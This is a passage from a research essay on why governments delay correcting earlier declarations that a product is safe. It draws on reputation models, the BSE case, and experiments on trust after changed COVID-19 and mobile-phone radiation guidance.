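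Suppose that half of all politicians are competent, and that competent politicians' policies succeed 80% of the time while incompetent politicians' policies succeed 40% of the time. A voter who sees a politician repeal a failed policy should lower the probability that the politician is competent from 50% to 25%. If voters expect politicians to repeal their failures, keeping a policy is a sign that it succeeded, and the probability rises to 67%. If they expect politicians never to repeal anything, keeping a policy leaves the probability at 50%. Repealing a failed policy instead of keeping it therefore hurts a politician's reputation for competence more when voters expect politicians to admit failure.

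Dur finds that politicians who care little about holding office repeal failed policies, those who care more repeal only some of them, and those who care enough never repeal them, even when the policies do more harm than good. If the policy is a decision to treat a product as safe, adding a precaution later corresponds to repealing it.

The result requires voters to know less than the politician. If they were certain that the policy had failed, they would learn nothing from a repeal, and it would not hurt the politician. In the 1999 draft of the paper, Dur also lets voters see an unreliable public signal of how the policy is doing. The politician then keeps bad policies in fewer circumstances after a signal of failure and in more circumstances after a signal of success. Good early news about a product would thus make a later correction harder.

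*Policy Gambles* (Majumdar and Mukand, 2004) models a government that cares about its reputation for electoral reasons. Such a government may persist with a policy despite public evidence that it has failed. Early in its term, it tends to choose policies that are too cautious or too radical, and later it tends to keep the policy it has.

Reputation can also explain why the original statement was too confident. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, consider a manager who makes a series of investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates the value of their information. Eventually the manager becomes too conservative and will not change the investments when new information arrives. A minister with the same motive would call a product perfectly safe on little evidence and later ignore better evidence. Bhaskar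 and Thomas add overconfidence to a model of this kind. In *The curse of overconfidence*, published by the World Economic Forum, they report that overconfidence worsens leaders' tendency to persist with inefficient policies, and that the mere perception that a leader might be overconfident has a similar effect.

Work on international crises suggests that the reversal cost grows over time. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models two states in a public confrontation, each of which can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs "audience costs" at home, which rise as the confrontation goes on. If safety assurances work the same way, each repetition raises K. In the illustration above, a government could correct itself at H = 6.6 when K was 1, but would wait until H = 11.6 once repetition had raised K to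 5.

In Fearon's model, though, the penalty for backing down is useful because states whose leaders would suffer it can signal their intentions more credibly. The same may be true of safety statements, since people have more reason to believe an official who would suffer heavily for being wrong. A government that could drop its assurances without penalty would find it easier to take precautions, but the public could rely less on those assurances.

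None of these theories assumes that the public demands zero risk. They give good reasons to expect that reversing a declaration of safety will be difficult and therefore delayed, but they don't show that partial measures become impossible. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone rely on the BSE documents for that part of their argument.

### How heavily voters punish a change of position

Most experiments with imaginary politicians find some penalty for changing position. Mike Tomz and Robert Van Houweling found that candidates who had changed position won 43% of the vote on average and consistent candidates 57%, according to The Stanford Review's *A Guide to Flip-Flopping*. LSE's *While the public punishes politicians who flip-flop, criticism from the media may* (2022) describes an online experiment on immigration policy in which candidates also lost favour if they switched after taking office. However,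 criticism of the switch by the media, voters or activists improved their ratings.

Nasr and Hoes (2023), in *The times they are a‐changin'*, found little sign that voters forgive a party for changing its position to follow the evidence. They showed 3,127 Germans statements by an invented party on vaccinating children against COVID-19 and on phasing out nuclear power. Some respondents read that the party had reversed its position because of new scientific evidence or a crisis, and others that it had done so to join a coalition or because it had a new leader. On vaccination, a reversal made people about half a point less likely to vote for the party on a seven-point scale, whatever the reason. Respondents even preferred a party that ignored new evidence to one that followed it, by about a quarter of a point. On nuclear power, a reversal in response to a crisis did not make people less likely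 to vote for the party, but one based on new science still did. Hartmann, Humphreys and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Revisions During Crisis*, likewise found that inconsistent official advice lowers perceived credibility and competence.

The penalty also depends on how people feel about the government. In Nasr and Hoes's experiment, it shrank as respondents' trust in politics rose, and vanished among the most trusting. British polls show something similar. Anthony Wells of the polling company YouGov told Big Issue that in July 2025, for the first time, more people called government U-turns a bad sign than a good one. In January 2026, Lord Ashcroft Polls' *U-turns, defections, social media, preferred coalitions, Britain and the US* also found that voters were more likely to see a U-turn as a sign of weakness than as a willingness to listen. Only one in ten thought the government was making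 progress, down from a quarter a year earlier. People who had voted Labour or Liberal Democrat in 2024 were slightly more likely to say that U-turns showed a government was listening.

Voters judge a change of position mainly by whether they like the new one. The political scientist Sarah Croco told MPR News (2024) that in her survey experiments she finds "no political cost at all" for a politician who switches to the position the respondent wants. Nasr and Hoes found that respondents rewarded a party for moving towards their own view, whatever its motive.

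Changing position is still risky for a politician, because a change that pleases some voters annoys others. In *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?*, Doherty, Dowling and Miller (2016) ran two experiments with an invented state representative who had changed his mind on abortion, pensions, nuclear power or sending troops to fight Islamic State. The damage varied by issue, and on abortion a switch 20 years ago did less harm than one last year. Overall, switching lost support unless a large majority favoured the new position. Strength of feeling also mattered. The researchers estimated that a switch on abortion would lose almost no support if 40% of the public strongly supported the new position, 40% mildly opposed it and the rest did not care. They also point out that people with no view on an issue gain nothing from the new position and can only hold the change against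 the politician.

When people are already frightened of a product, restricting it moves the government towards what they want, and it may face almost no political penalty for reversing its earlier assurance. When people have believed the assurance, or have never thought about the matter, a restriction pleases hardly anyone and the government faces the full penalty. A precaution taken before the public is worried is therefore likely to do the government the most political damage, even though it may prevent the most harm.

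Germany's reversal on nuclear power carried little political risk. In October 2010 the government gave up an earlier plan to close the country's nuclear plants. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it quickly shut 7 of the 17 and promised to close the rest by 2022. Meyer and Schoen (2017), in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, argue that the governing parties could not expect to win votes by reversing their position but could avoid losing them. They use survey data to show that those parties' own supporters had become more sceptical of nuclear power, so the government was following its voters when it changed course.

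All this is indirect evidence about safety declarations. Most of the experiments concern divisive issues such as abortion and immigration, and none of those described here involves a politician retracting a claim that something is safe. Respondents also knew very little about the imaginary politicians apart from the change of position, so the experiments probably exaggerate how much the change matters. On the other hand, voters' reactions are only part of what deters a government from reversing its position. MAFF was at least as worried about exports and demands for further controls, which a survey of voting intentions would not measure.

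### When it pays to correct early

A serious objection to the whole argument is that a speaker who sticks to a false assurance may suffer far more when the truth comes out than they would have from an early correction, as the British government probably did after March 1996. A far-sighted speaker should foresee this and correct the statement early, in which case the penalty for reversing would do little harm.

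Whether a speaker corrects an early statement that something is safe depends on how likely exposure is and whether the speaker will still be there to take the blame. Suppose correcting the statement now would do the speaker 5 units of damage, and exposure later would do 50. There is a 20% chance that the product is harmful, and if it is, a 5% chance each year that the harm comes to light. A minister who expects to stay for two years faces about a 2% chance of exposure and expected damage of 1, so the minister keeps quiet. An agency that expects to bear the blame at any time in the next 20 years faces a 13% chance and expected damage of 6.4, so it corrects the statement now.

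BSE partly fits this account. MacGregor, who refused the slaughter scheme, had left the post years before the link with vCJD emerged, while the permanent officials who wanted the scheme worried about later blame. But officials also talked ministers out of new rules on cattle heads in 1990, so a long career in the ministry was evidently not enough to make people far-sighted.

A short term does not always encourage delay. In Dur's model, a politician who faces no further election repeals every failed policy, because he or she no longer has a reputation to protect. Politicians have the strongest incentive to keep quiet when they face an election soon and expect any harm to emerge after it, as almost all do with diseases that take decades to appear.

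A government that puts off testing for a hazard, as MAFF did, also makes it less likely that test results will contradict it. Giving an independent body the power and money to look for harm would make an error more likely to be exposed, and so make correcting it early more appealing. But if Majumdar and Mukand are right, some governments would keep to their original position even when the evidence was public.

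If the reversal cost rises each time the assurance is repeated, a speaker who expects to correct it eventually should do so at once. But speakers seldom know that they will have to. In the example above, there is an 80% chance that the product is harmless, so a speaker who keeps quiet will probably never be exposed, and would then look wiser than a colleague who had incurred a reversal cost of 5 to withdraw a true statement.

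## What a later correction does to public trust

No experiment on politicians who change position involves withdrawing a safety claim. Experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic came closer, often using two stages. Participants first read a confident or an uncertain version of an official statement and rate how much they trust the speaker. They then read news that contradicts the statement and rate their trust again. If the confident speaker loses more trust than the uncertain one, uncertain wording would have avoided the extra loss.

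### Confident and uncertain statements before bad news

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, ran an experiment with 328 British adults in November 2020, before most people knew how well the first vaccines worked. Participants imagined a government representative announcing a new vaccine on the news. In the confident version, the representative said that the vaccine was 60% effective, that there was "a very good chance" it would work for the listener, and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. In the uncertain version, the representative said that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, that there might be things the representative did not yet know, and that the government "may" be able to lift restrictions. All participants then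 imagined reading, a week later, that the vaccine was nearer 40% effective according to the most reliable research.

The researchers expected the uncertain announcement to make a worse first impression, but the two groups trusted the speaker equally. After the bad news, the group that had heard the confident announcement trusted the speaker less than the other group did. The difference was fairly small, at 0.34 standard deviations, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.55, so the true effect could be much smaller or somewhat larger. With a difference of 0.34, a random member of the uncertain group would trust the speaker more than a random member of the confident group about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The confident group's intention to get vaccinated also fell further, but the gap between the groups after the news was only 0.20 standard deviations and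 could be due to chance.

Trust fell in both groups, and the bad news had a much larger effect than the wording. The general fall in trust had a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size from 0 to 1) of 0.37, compared with 0.03 for the extra fall in the confident group. Uncertain wording reduced the loss of trust but did not prevent most of it.

The uncertain speaker was wrong too, since 40% lies below the range of 50% to 70%. Admitting that some things were still unknown may have protected this speaker, or the more careful promise about restrictions may have. The two announcements differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The confident speaker was also far from categorical, since he or she gave a figure and conceded that the vaccine might not work for everyone. An official who had simply said "The vaccine works" might have lost more trust, but Batteux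 and colleagues did not test that.

*When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of a safety statement that is later corrected. Its 800 participants read a public health authority's statement that there was no link between a new COVID-19 vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle. One version expressed no uncertainty, and a second called the finding uncertain without saying why. The other two gave a reason, either that the estimate was imprecise because few people had received the vaccine so far or that the authority had not accounted for all the patients. Participants then learned that new data did show a link. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start, and explaining the uncertainty did not appear to do harm.

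British ministers were in roughly this position over beef, where officials denied a specific danger that later evidence confirmed. The comparison is limited because the vaccine was fictitious and the participants were mostly young, educated and used to the internet. Dries called the set-up "very artificial" in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), and would not conclude from it that franker scientists would have kept more trust during the real pandemic.

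Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns (2024), in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, used a larger sample and a cleaner comparison. On 22 December 2020 they asked 2,165 people in Britain to imagine being offered a COVID-19 vaccine. Half of the experiment concerned its effectiveness and half its safety. Everyone saw the same best estimate from the manufacturer, either alone, with a confidence interval, or with the interval and an explanation of why nobody could be more exact. Later in the survey, they read that the manufacturer had reported results from the first few months of use, which were worse than the best estimate but just inside the interval. In the safety half, for example, the rate of serious side effects rose from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

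Adding the interval did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. The only drawback at the first stage was that people who read the interval with the explanation rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale, perhaps because the explanation mentioned that side effects might emerge later. After the update, people who had seen an interval for effectiveness were more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen only the best estimate. They were also more likely to say the results were what they had expected, which supports the researchers' theory that news does less damage when it falls within the range people are prepared for.

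The pattern for safety was similar but not quite statistically significant. One reason may be that the update changed people's ratings so little. The risk had tripled, which among 50 million users would mean 30,000 serious side effects instead of 10,000, yet the average safety rating fell by only about a quarter of a point. Even among people who had seen no interval, 36% said the vaccine was as safe as they had expected. Stedtnitz and colleagues suggest that both numbers looked very small. If so, an official who has given a low figure may be able to triple it without causing much alarm, but one who has said the risk is zero does not have that option.

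Every participant in that experiment saw a number, so the comparison was between two graded statements, one more informative than the other. The experiment measured people's views of the vaccine, not their trust in whoever had described it.

Admitting uncertainty also seems to protect trust outside medicine, though not in every case. Batteux and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found intelligence analysts more credible, and blamed them less for a terrorist attack, if the analysts had stated their uncertainty. Financial forecasters who had not admitted uncertainty seemed less trustworthy once their forecasts failed. But in a study of geological forecasts, uncertain and confident forecasters lost about the same credibility after an unlikely event. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* describes an experiment in which people received advice from an artificial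 agent they worked with. At first, they trusted the agent equally whether or not it gave a measure of uncertainty with its advice. After it made an error, they trusted it more if it had given that measure, and they still did at the third measurement.

### Reversed forecasts and changed guidance

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) describes five survey experiments that the two researchers ran on more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020, about the models that forecast the spread of COVID-19. They found that playing down the uncertainty in the forecasts can raise support in the short term, but that reversing a forecast can shrink the gain or even reduce trust in science.

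*Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), a Cornell University press release, reports that overconfident accounts focusing on the most frightening projections raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science. Officials who overstate a danger therefore face the same risk as those who overstate safety.

Other researchers have reminded people of a real first statement by the authorities instead of changing what it said. In early April 2020, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 Americans the latest projection of COVID-19 deaths from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. Some participants first read examples of President Trump playing down the threat. Those participants trusted the government less and were less likely to change their own estimates of the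 death toll in response to the projection.

This second result matters for policy because many precautions depend on people believing a warning. If an early reassurance makes the public discount later warnings, then advice and labels, which are among the cheapest policy measures, will be less effective when the government finally uses them. But the experiment may not isolate the effect of inconsistency. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) point out in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* that participants may have reacted to the original downplaying, which clashed with their own impression of the danger, rather than to the change of message.

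Gretton and colleagues wrote closely matched consistent and inconsistent messages. In their first study, 300 people in Canada and the United States read four short passages about official advice and scientific findings on COVID-19. In one passage, officials recommended wearing masks, having previously either advised against them (the inconsistent version) or recommended them (the consistent version). After reading the inconsistent passages, people rated the expertise of public health authorities about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. Ratings of the authorities' trustworthiness were about 0.3 points lower, a difference just short of statistical significance.

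The effect on people's plans was inconsistent. Canadians who read about changes were much less inclined to download a contact-tracing app (2.41 on a five-point scale, against 3.16), but Americans were not. Intentions to get vaccinated did not change noticeably in either country, perhaps because more than 80% of participants already planned to.

The changes in this study were mostly toward more precaution, the kind of revision that a safety declaration makes awkward. Gretton and colleagues do not know whether relaxing a precaution would do the same harm, but they think people might be more forgiving of officials who had erred on the side of caution. The study also had no group that read neither version, so some of the gap may reflect a bonus for consistency rather than a penalty for change.

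Changing advice does not always reduce trust in the adviser. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a research review, describes a study by Lyons and colleagues in which a change in the recommended use of antibiotics left the credibility of doctors and medical experts intact. It also describes a study of messages about red meat and cancer, in which open disagreement among researchers or findings reduced trust in scientists more clearly than a change of guidance from a single source did. A government may therefore lose less trust by revising its own advice than by standing by an assurance while its scientists contradict it in public.

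### Forewarning

If changing advice does harm because people see the change as incompetence or dishonesty, telling them in advance that advice will change might help. In their second study, with 1,399 Americans, Gretton and colleagues gave half the participants a 98-word message before the passages about COVID-19. In it, the researchers explained that better evidence may replace today's best evidence, and that scientific knowledge is therefore "evolving and improving". They then asked readers to imagine being a public health authority that always followed the best available science and so would have to change its recommendations as the science changed.

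| Average rating | Consistent guidance, no forewarning | Changed guidance, no forewarning | Consistent guidance, forewarning | Changed guidance, forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise of health authorities (1–7) | 5.30 | 4.91 | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Trustworthiness of health authorities (1–7) | 5.17 | 4.80 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Intention to get vaccinated (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.87 |

Without the forewarning, reading about changes lowered all three ratings. With it, the difference between changed and consistent guidance disappeared.

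The table also shows that the forewarning closed the gap partly by lowering ratings when guidance had stayed the same. For expertise, that loss was 0.29 points, compared with a gain of 0.18 points when guidance had changed. If these averages are accurate, an authority concerned only with its reputation for expertise should give the forewarning if it thinks the chance of having to change its advice is above about 62%. For trustworthiness, where the gain is 0.28 and the loss 0.19, the threshold is about 40%. The averages are too imprecise to support these exact thresholds, and the loss of trustworthiness may be due to chance. But they suggest why officials who feel sure of their position seldom volunteer that they might revise it.

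Participants got the forewarning from the researchers, not from the authority whose advice had changed. Gretton and colleagues acknowledge that people might dismiss the same words from a health official as an excuse. Related messages have had mixed results. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in Spain in which messages about an imaginary flu outbreak were attributed to a senior health ministry official. Expressing uncertainty lowered trust in the ministry, even when the message added that nobody ever has perfect knowledge of health risks.

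Judging a message by how much trust it preserves has another problem. The forewarning doesn't depend on whether the authority had been careful, so it could equally protect an authority that had ignored good evidence. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Dries makes the related point to Undark that audiences give trust, while trustworthiness is a property of the speaker, and that trust in an untrustworthy speaker does harm. When the link between BSE and vCJD came out, it was reasonable for people to trust the government's statements about food less.

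### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust at the start

Officials who leave out uncertainty usually fear an immediate loss of trust, but on average that fear looks exaggerated. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments that compared statements with and without uncertainty and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the experiments found no significant effect. There was also no overall effect in the seven studies without major flaws of method, where the control message contained no uncertainty and the messages were otherwise identical.

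This meta-analysis found that stating uncertainty does not increase trust either, but that need not contradict the two-stage experiments. Most research on the subject uses a single stage, as Stedtnitz and colleagues note, and so cannot detect a benefit that appears only after bad news. Batteux and colleagues also found no difference at their first stage. The meta-analysis is good evidence that stating uncertainty usually does the speaker little harm, but much weaker evidence on whether it helps later. Dries and colleagues also found that some control messages asserted certainty and others merely failed to mention uncertainty. An official who says "The vaccine is safe" is asserting certainty, and many of the experiments may not have tested that.

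An average of zero can also hide effects that cancel out. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, reviewed 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly improved credibility (d = 0.09), while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect (d = −0.12). The effect also depends on how uncertainty is expressed. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found in a survey experiment with 10,519 people that giving a COVID-19 statistic as a range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but did not affect trust in its source. They also found that mentioning uncertainty without quantifying it lowered trust in the information more than a range did.

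People's existing beliefs also affect how they respond to uncertainty. Dries, McDowell and colleagues expected people to resent uncertainty more when the evidence supported what they already thought (*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, 2025). A caveat about vaccine safety may irritate someone who is sure that vaccines are safe but seem honest to someone who has doubts. A health authority usually has to address both people with the same words.

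Officials also care about what people do, not just whether people trust them. *Navigating doubt* (2026) found that stating uncertainty about a new treatment made people less willing to accept it and made them think it less effective, even though the source of the uncertainty made no difference to how credible they found the message. That may be the right response if the treatment's benefits are uncertain, but it is unwelcome to anyone whose job is to promote the treatment. MAFF had a similar problem, because it wanted people to keep buying British beef as well as to believe the ministry. Even if it could have admitted a small risk without losing anyone's trust, some people might have stopped eating beef, and that was reason enough for MAFF to keep quiet.

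### The CDC's new wording on vaccines and autism

The strongest recent evidence that stating uncertainty can do harm concerns the CDC's web page on vaccines and autism. The CDC revised the page in 2025 at the direction of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long campaigned against vaccines. The earlier version said clearly that vaccines do not cause autism, in line with a large body of research. The new one said studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism.

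Böhm and colleagues (2026), in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, showed the CDC's old and new wording to different groups of American adults. The 2,989 participants included a control group that read neither version, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. People who read the new wording judged vaccines to be riskier and were less willing to get vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less and were more inclined towards conspiracy theories. The effect was similar across political parties.

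The authority that expressed doubt lost trust, and the one that denied any link did better. The researchers attribute this to the state of the evidence. One of them, Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, said in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) that stressing uncertainty where scientists broadly agree can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence". The researchers do not regard their study as an argument against openness, although the result seems to favour categorical declarations. They want officials to state uncertainty in proportion to what scientists know.

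This explanation fits the other experiments. In the uncertain version of the announcement that Batteux and colleagues tested, listeners could tell how much doubt there was from the range "between 50% and 70%", which they can't do from the phrase "not ruled out". By the rule of three, even a very large study that finds no cases leaves some risk possible, so the phrase is true of every vaccine and every possible harm. Listeners reasonably assume that a health agency would not mention a possible harm unless it had reason to suspect it, and they conclude that the danger is real.

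The stronger the evidence for a statement, the less trust a speaker can expect to preserve by expressing uncertainty. Suppose that uncertain wording loses the speaker c units of trust now but prevents a loss of b units if the statement later proves wrong, which has probability p. If trust is the only concern, the speaker should express uncertainty when pb is greater than c. In the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, b was 0.34 standard deviations. With that value, a 50% chance of a correction gives an expected benefit of 0.17, which easily outweighs an initial loss close to zero. A 1 in 1,000 chance gives an expected benefit of 0.0003, which is smaller than almost any initial loss.

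British ministers in 1990 might have said that they too were in the second position, but hardly anyone had looked for BSE in people, and the government's own advisers had warned against a categorical denial. By contrast, many researchers had looked for a link between vaccines and autism and had not found one. A low estimate of p needs that kind of research behind it, however confident the minister feels.

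The experiment by Böhm and colleagues does not prove that disproportionate doubt caused the damage, though. The new page also accused health authorities of having "ignored" studies supporting a link, which could by itself lower trust in the CDC. And it suggested that experts disagree, which people tend to take worse than other kinds of uncertainty. The experiment did not include a third text that described the remaining doubt in proportion, for example by saying how small any undetected effect would have to be, so it cannot show whether readers reacted to the uncertainty itself or to the way the page presented it.

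The study also does not measure how much trust people lose when an agency reverses its position. Each participant read only one version of the page, so the loss of trust came from the new page's content rather than from the CDC's change of position.

### Trust outside the experiments

Nearly all of these experiments used online volunteers, who mostly read about imaginary vaccines or authorities and answered within minutes. A correction in the same survey as the original statement is very different from one that comes six years later, as the correction about beef did. By then, people may have forgotten the exact wording, which would reduce the damage to trust. They may also have eaten the product for years because of the original statement, which would make them much angrier than a participant who has lost nothing.

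Another limitation is that participants typically read a statement once, whereas ministers gave their assurances about beef many times. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on what happens to trust when a speaker expresses uncertainty repeatedly, a gap that matters because real uncertainties often take years to resolve. These experiments also don't compare officials who volunteer a correction with officials whose errors are exposed by someone else, which would show how much trust an early correction preserves.

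Evidence from real governments is thin and mixed. *National health governance, science and the media* compares how Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom handled COVID-19 in 2020. German politicians repeatedly stressed how little they knew, which the researchers think made it much easier to change their message later. The British and Swedish authorities claimed from early on that science and evidence supported their approach. Between the first and second waves, public confidence in the government's handling fell by 0.73 points in Britain and 0.36 in Germany, as the theory would predict. But it fell by only 0.14 in Sweden, where people thought it inappropriate to communicate uncertainty because it might cause fear. The three countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot settle whether early confidence leads to a greater loss of trust.

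Overconfidence may reduce trust among the people who are hardest to persuade. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that scientists' and politicians' statements about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of that group, or a fifth of the whole sample, felt that important information had been missing, including about harms and uncertainties. People are not always good at explaining their own attitudes, and those who already disliked the vaccines had a motive to blame the officials. Still, the survey suggests that a loss of trust over one product can spread to others.

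None of this research observes a government deciding whether to take a precaution. The experiments measure how the public responds to a speaker, whereas policy depends on the response officials expect. Stedtnitz and colleagues suspect that politicians overestimate the harm of admitting uncertainty and overlook the later benefit. If so, some officials make categorical declarations to avoid a loss of trust that would probably have been small, then put off precautions because retracting those declarations would lose them more trust.

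## Why a new precaution is read as a sign of danger

A precaution can alarm even people who trust the official announcing it. Most people cannot judge for themselves whether a preservative or a radio signal is harmful, so they look at what officials do, assuming that officials know more. If a health ministry tells schools to stop serving a certain food, parents who had never thought about that food will suspect that the ministry has found something. MAFF officials feared this reaction when they decided against making BSE notifiable.

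### What a precaution tells the public

How much a precaution should worry a listener depends on how likely the agency was to take it even if the product were harmless. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 5% chance that a product is harmful. A cautious agency would take the precaution for 90% of harmful products and 60% of harmless ones, so when it acts, the listener's estimate should rise only to about 7% under Bayes' theorem. A reluctant agency would take it for 50% of harmful products and 5% of harmless ones, so when it acts, the estimate should rise to about 34%.

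An agency that has called a product safe is reluctant to take precautions later because doing so means contradicting itself. As in the simple model of reversal costs, it will wait for a greater expected harm than an agency that has made no declaration. Anyone who understood this would infer from a later precaution that the expected harm was large, so the earlier declaration should make the precaution more alarming.

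That is a hypothesis, and it is complicated by the fact that people who believe a declaration start out less worried. If the assurance had lowered the listener's estimate from 5% to 1%, the reluctant agency's precaution would raise it to about 9%, a ninefold increase but still well below 34%. A test would have to measure both how much people's estimates rise and how high they end up.

Psychologists have proposed another explanation, which does not assume that people reason about what officials know. In *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues discuss the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs clash. Someone who hears that exposure limits are safe, but also that reducing exposure would be wise, can end this discomfort by deciding that the limits are not safe.

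### Experiments with mobile phones

Most experiments on this reaction concern mobile phones, because several governments recommended precautions without evidence of harm. In Britain, an expert group under Sir William Stewart reported in 2000 that the balance of evidence showed no harm to health from phone radiation, but still recommended a precautionary approach until scientists knew more. Among other countries, Switzerland tightened its exposure limits and the Netherlands gave residents a say in where base stations went (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005, *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*). Policy-makers hoped these measures would calm people.

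To find out, Wiedemann and Schütz asked 246 people, mostly young, at the University of Innsbruck to read a short text about "electrosmog" in October 2003. Everyone read that an international commission considered the current exposure limits adequate. One group read about no precautions. The others also read about one of three:

- the commission's advice to keep exposure from phones as low as possible
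- demands from local communities to keep base stations away from schools and hospitals
- Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods.

Participants who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who did not. The difference was statistically significant for the demands about schools and for the Swiss limits, and just missed significance for the general advice. In a second experiment with 84 people, the precaution was that residents should help choose sites for base stations. Reading about it lowered people's trust that the authorities were protecting public health, but did not clearly affect how threatened they felt.

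The three precautions in the first experiment raised worry by similar amounts, although making a limit ten times stricter is a much bigger step than advising people to keep exposure low. If that is generally true, small precautions cause almost as much alarm as large ones, and their benefits would be too small to justify it. But the groups were too small to show that the effects were equal. The result for schools and hospitals also fits poorly with the theory that people infer what officials know, because local communities have no inside knowledge to reveal.

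Later studies found weaker effects. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in nine countries that varied the type of precaution, how it was framed, and whether participants rated phones or base stations first. The experiment found only partial support for the idea that precautions increase worry, and none for the idea that they reduce it. *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) includes a meta-analysis of studies on precautionary information. On average, this information raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26) and that of base stations by 0.17 (0.10 to 0.24). With a difference of that size, if one person who had read about precautions and one who had not were picked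 at random, the first would perceive more risk about 55% of the time.

The worry does not seem to make people feel ill. In their 2018 experiment on symptoms, Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues gave 137 people in Karlsruhe official information about Wi-Fi, either with or without precautionary advice such as using a cable where possible. Each participant then sat in front of an antenna and was told that it would emit a field in six two-minute trials. It emitted nothing, but 61% of participants said they had perceived the field at least once. Those who had read the advice reported perceiving it in 2.1 trials on average and the others in 1.5, a difference that could be due to chance, and their symptoms did not increase noticeably more. People's earlier beliefs about the danger predicted how they felt much better than whether they had read the advice.

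### Whether any information would have the same effect

Reading anything about radiation may worry people, with precautions adding little. *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* (Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft, 2016) describes an earlier study in which information about phone radiation made phones seem riskier whether or not it came with precautionary advice. The paper's own experiment, with 1,717 Australians, therefore included a group that read nothing. On a seven-point scale, that group rated the danger of phone radiation at 4.07, people who read that the exposure limits were safe rated it at 4.21, and people who also read about precautions rated it at 4.35. None of these differences was statistically significant, but if the averages are right, the reassurance increased worry as much as the precautions did.

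The Karlsruhe experiment suggests otherwise. People who read only the safety information came to see Wi-Fi as slightly less dangerous, while those who also read the precautionary advice hardly changed their minds. The difference between the two groups was again small enough to be due to chance.

Explaining the apparent contradiction between "safe" and "take care" made no significant difference to worry in a study by Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft. They told some of their Australian participants that the advice was for people who wanted to reduce their exposure, and did not mean that science had shown a benefit. They had reason to expect this to help, because in British focus groups that they cite, one participant called it "quite contradictory" to report no evidence of risk and then recommend caution, and another said of the authorities, "I'm sure they know more than they're letting on". Explaining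 how well the precautions worked raised the perceived danger of using a phone without them from 4.55 to 5.05, perhaps because an effective measure implies that there is something to protect against.

Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, tried a different explanation with 2,169 people in Germany and Greece. One group read basic information about phones and 5G, and a second also read tips for reducing exposure. A third read all of this plus an explanation that precaution deals with unproven risks and prevention with known ones.

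| Average rating (1–7) | Basic information | With tips | With tips and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about radiation from phones and base stations | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger of phones if the user takes no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger of phones if the user takes precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in radiation protection authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |
| Consistency of the text | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.36 |

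The tips alone raised only the perceived danger of using a phone without precautions. They did not reduce trust, and people found the text more consistent when it included them. The group that also read the explanation was more worried on all three measures of risk than the group given basic information. But the group that read the explanation also had the most to read, and may have taken the length of the text as a sign that the subject was serious.

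The same team had found even less in a companion study of 1,448 people, *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025). In Germany, tips raised the perceived danger of using a phone without precautions from 3.21 to 3.56, but they had no significant effect in Greece, where people were more worried to begin with.

The recent experiments may have found weaker results because they gave people tips they could follow themselves, whereas the early ones mostly described measures taken by authorities. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues suggest that tips give people a sense of control, while official measures leave them dependent on other people's decisions. They have not compared the two directly. If they are right, restrictions and limits that only a government can impose cause the most alarm.

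### Whether an earlier assurance makes it worse

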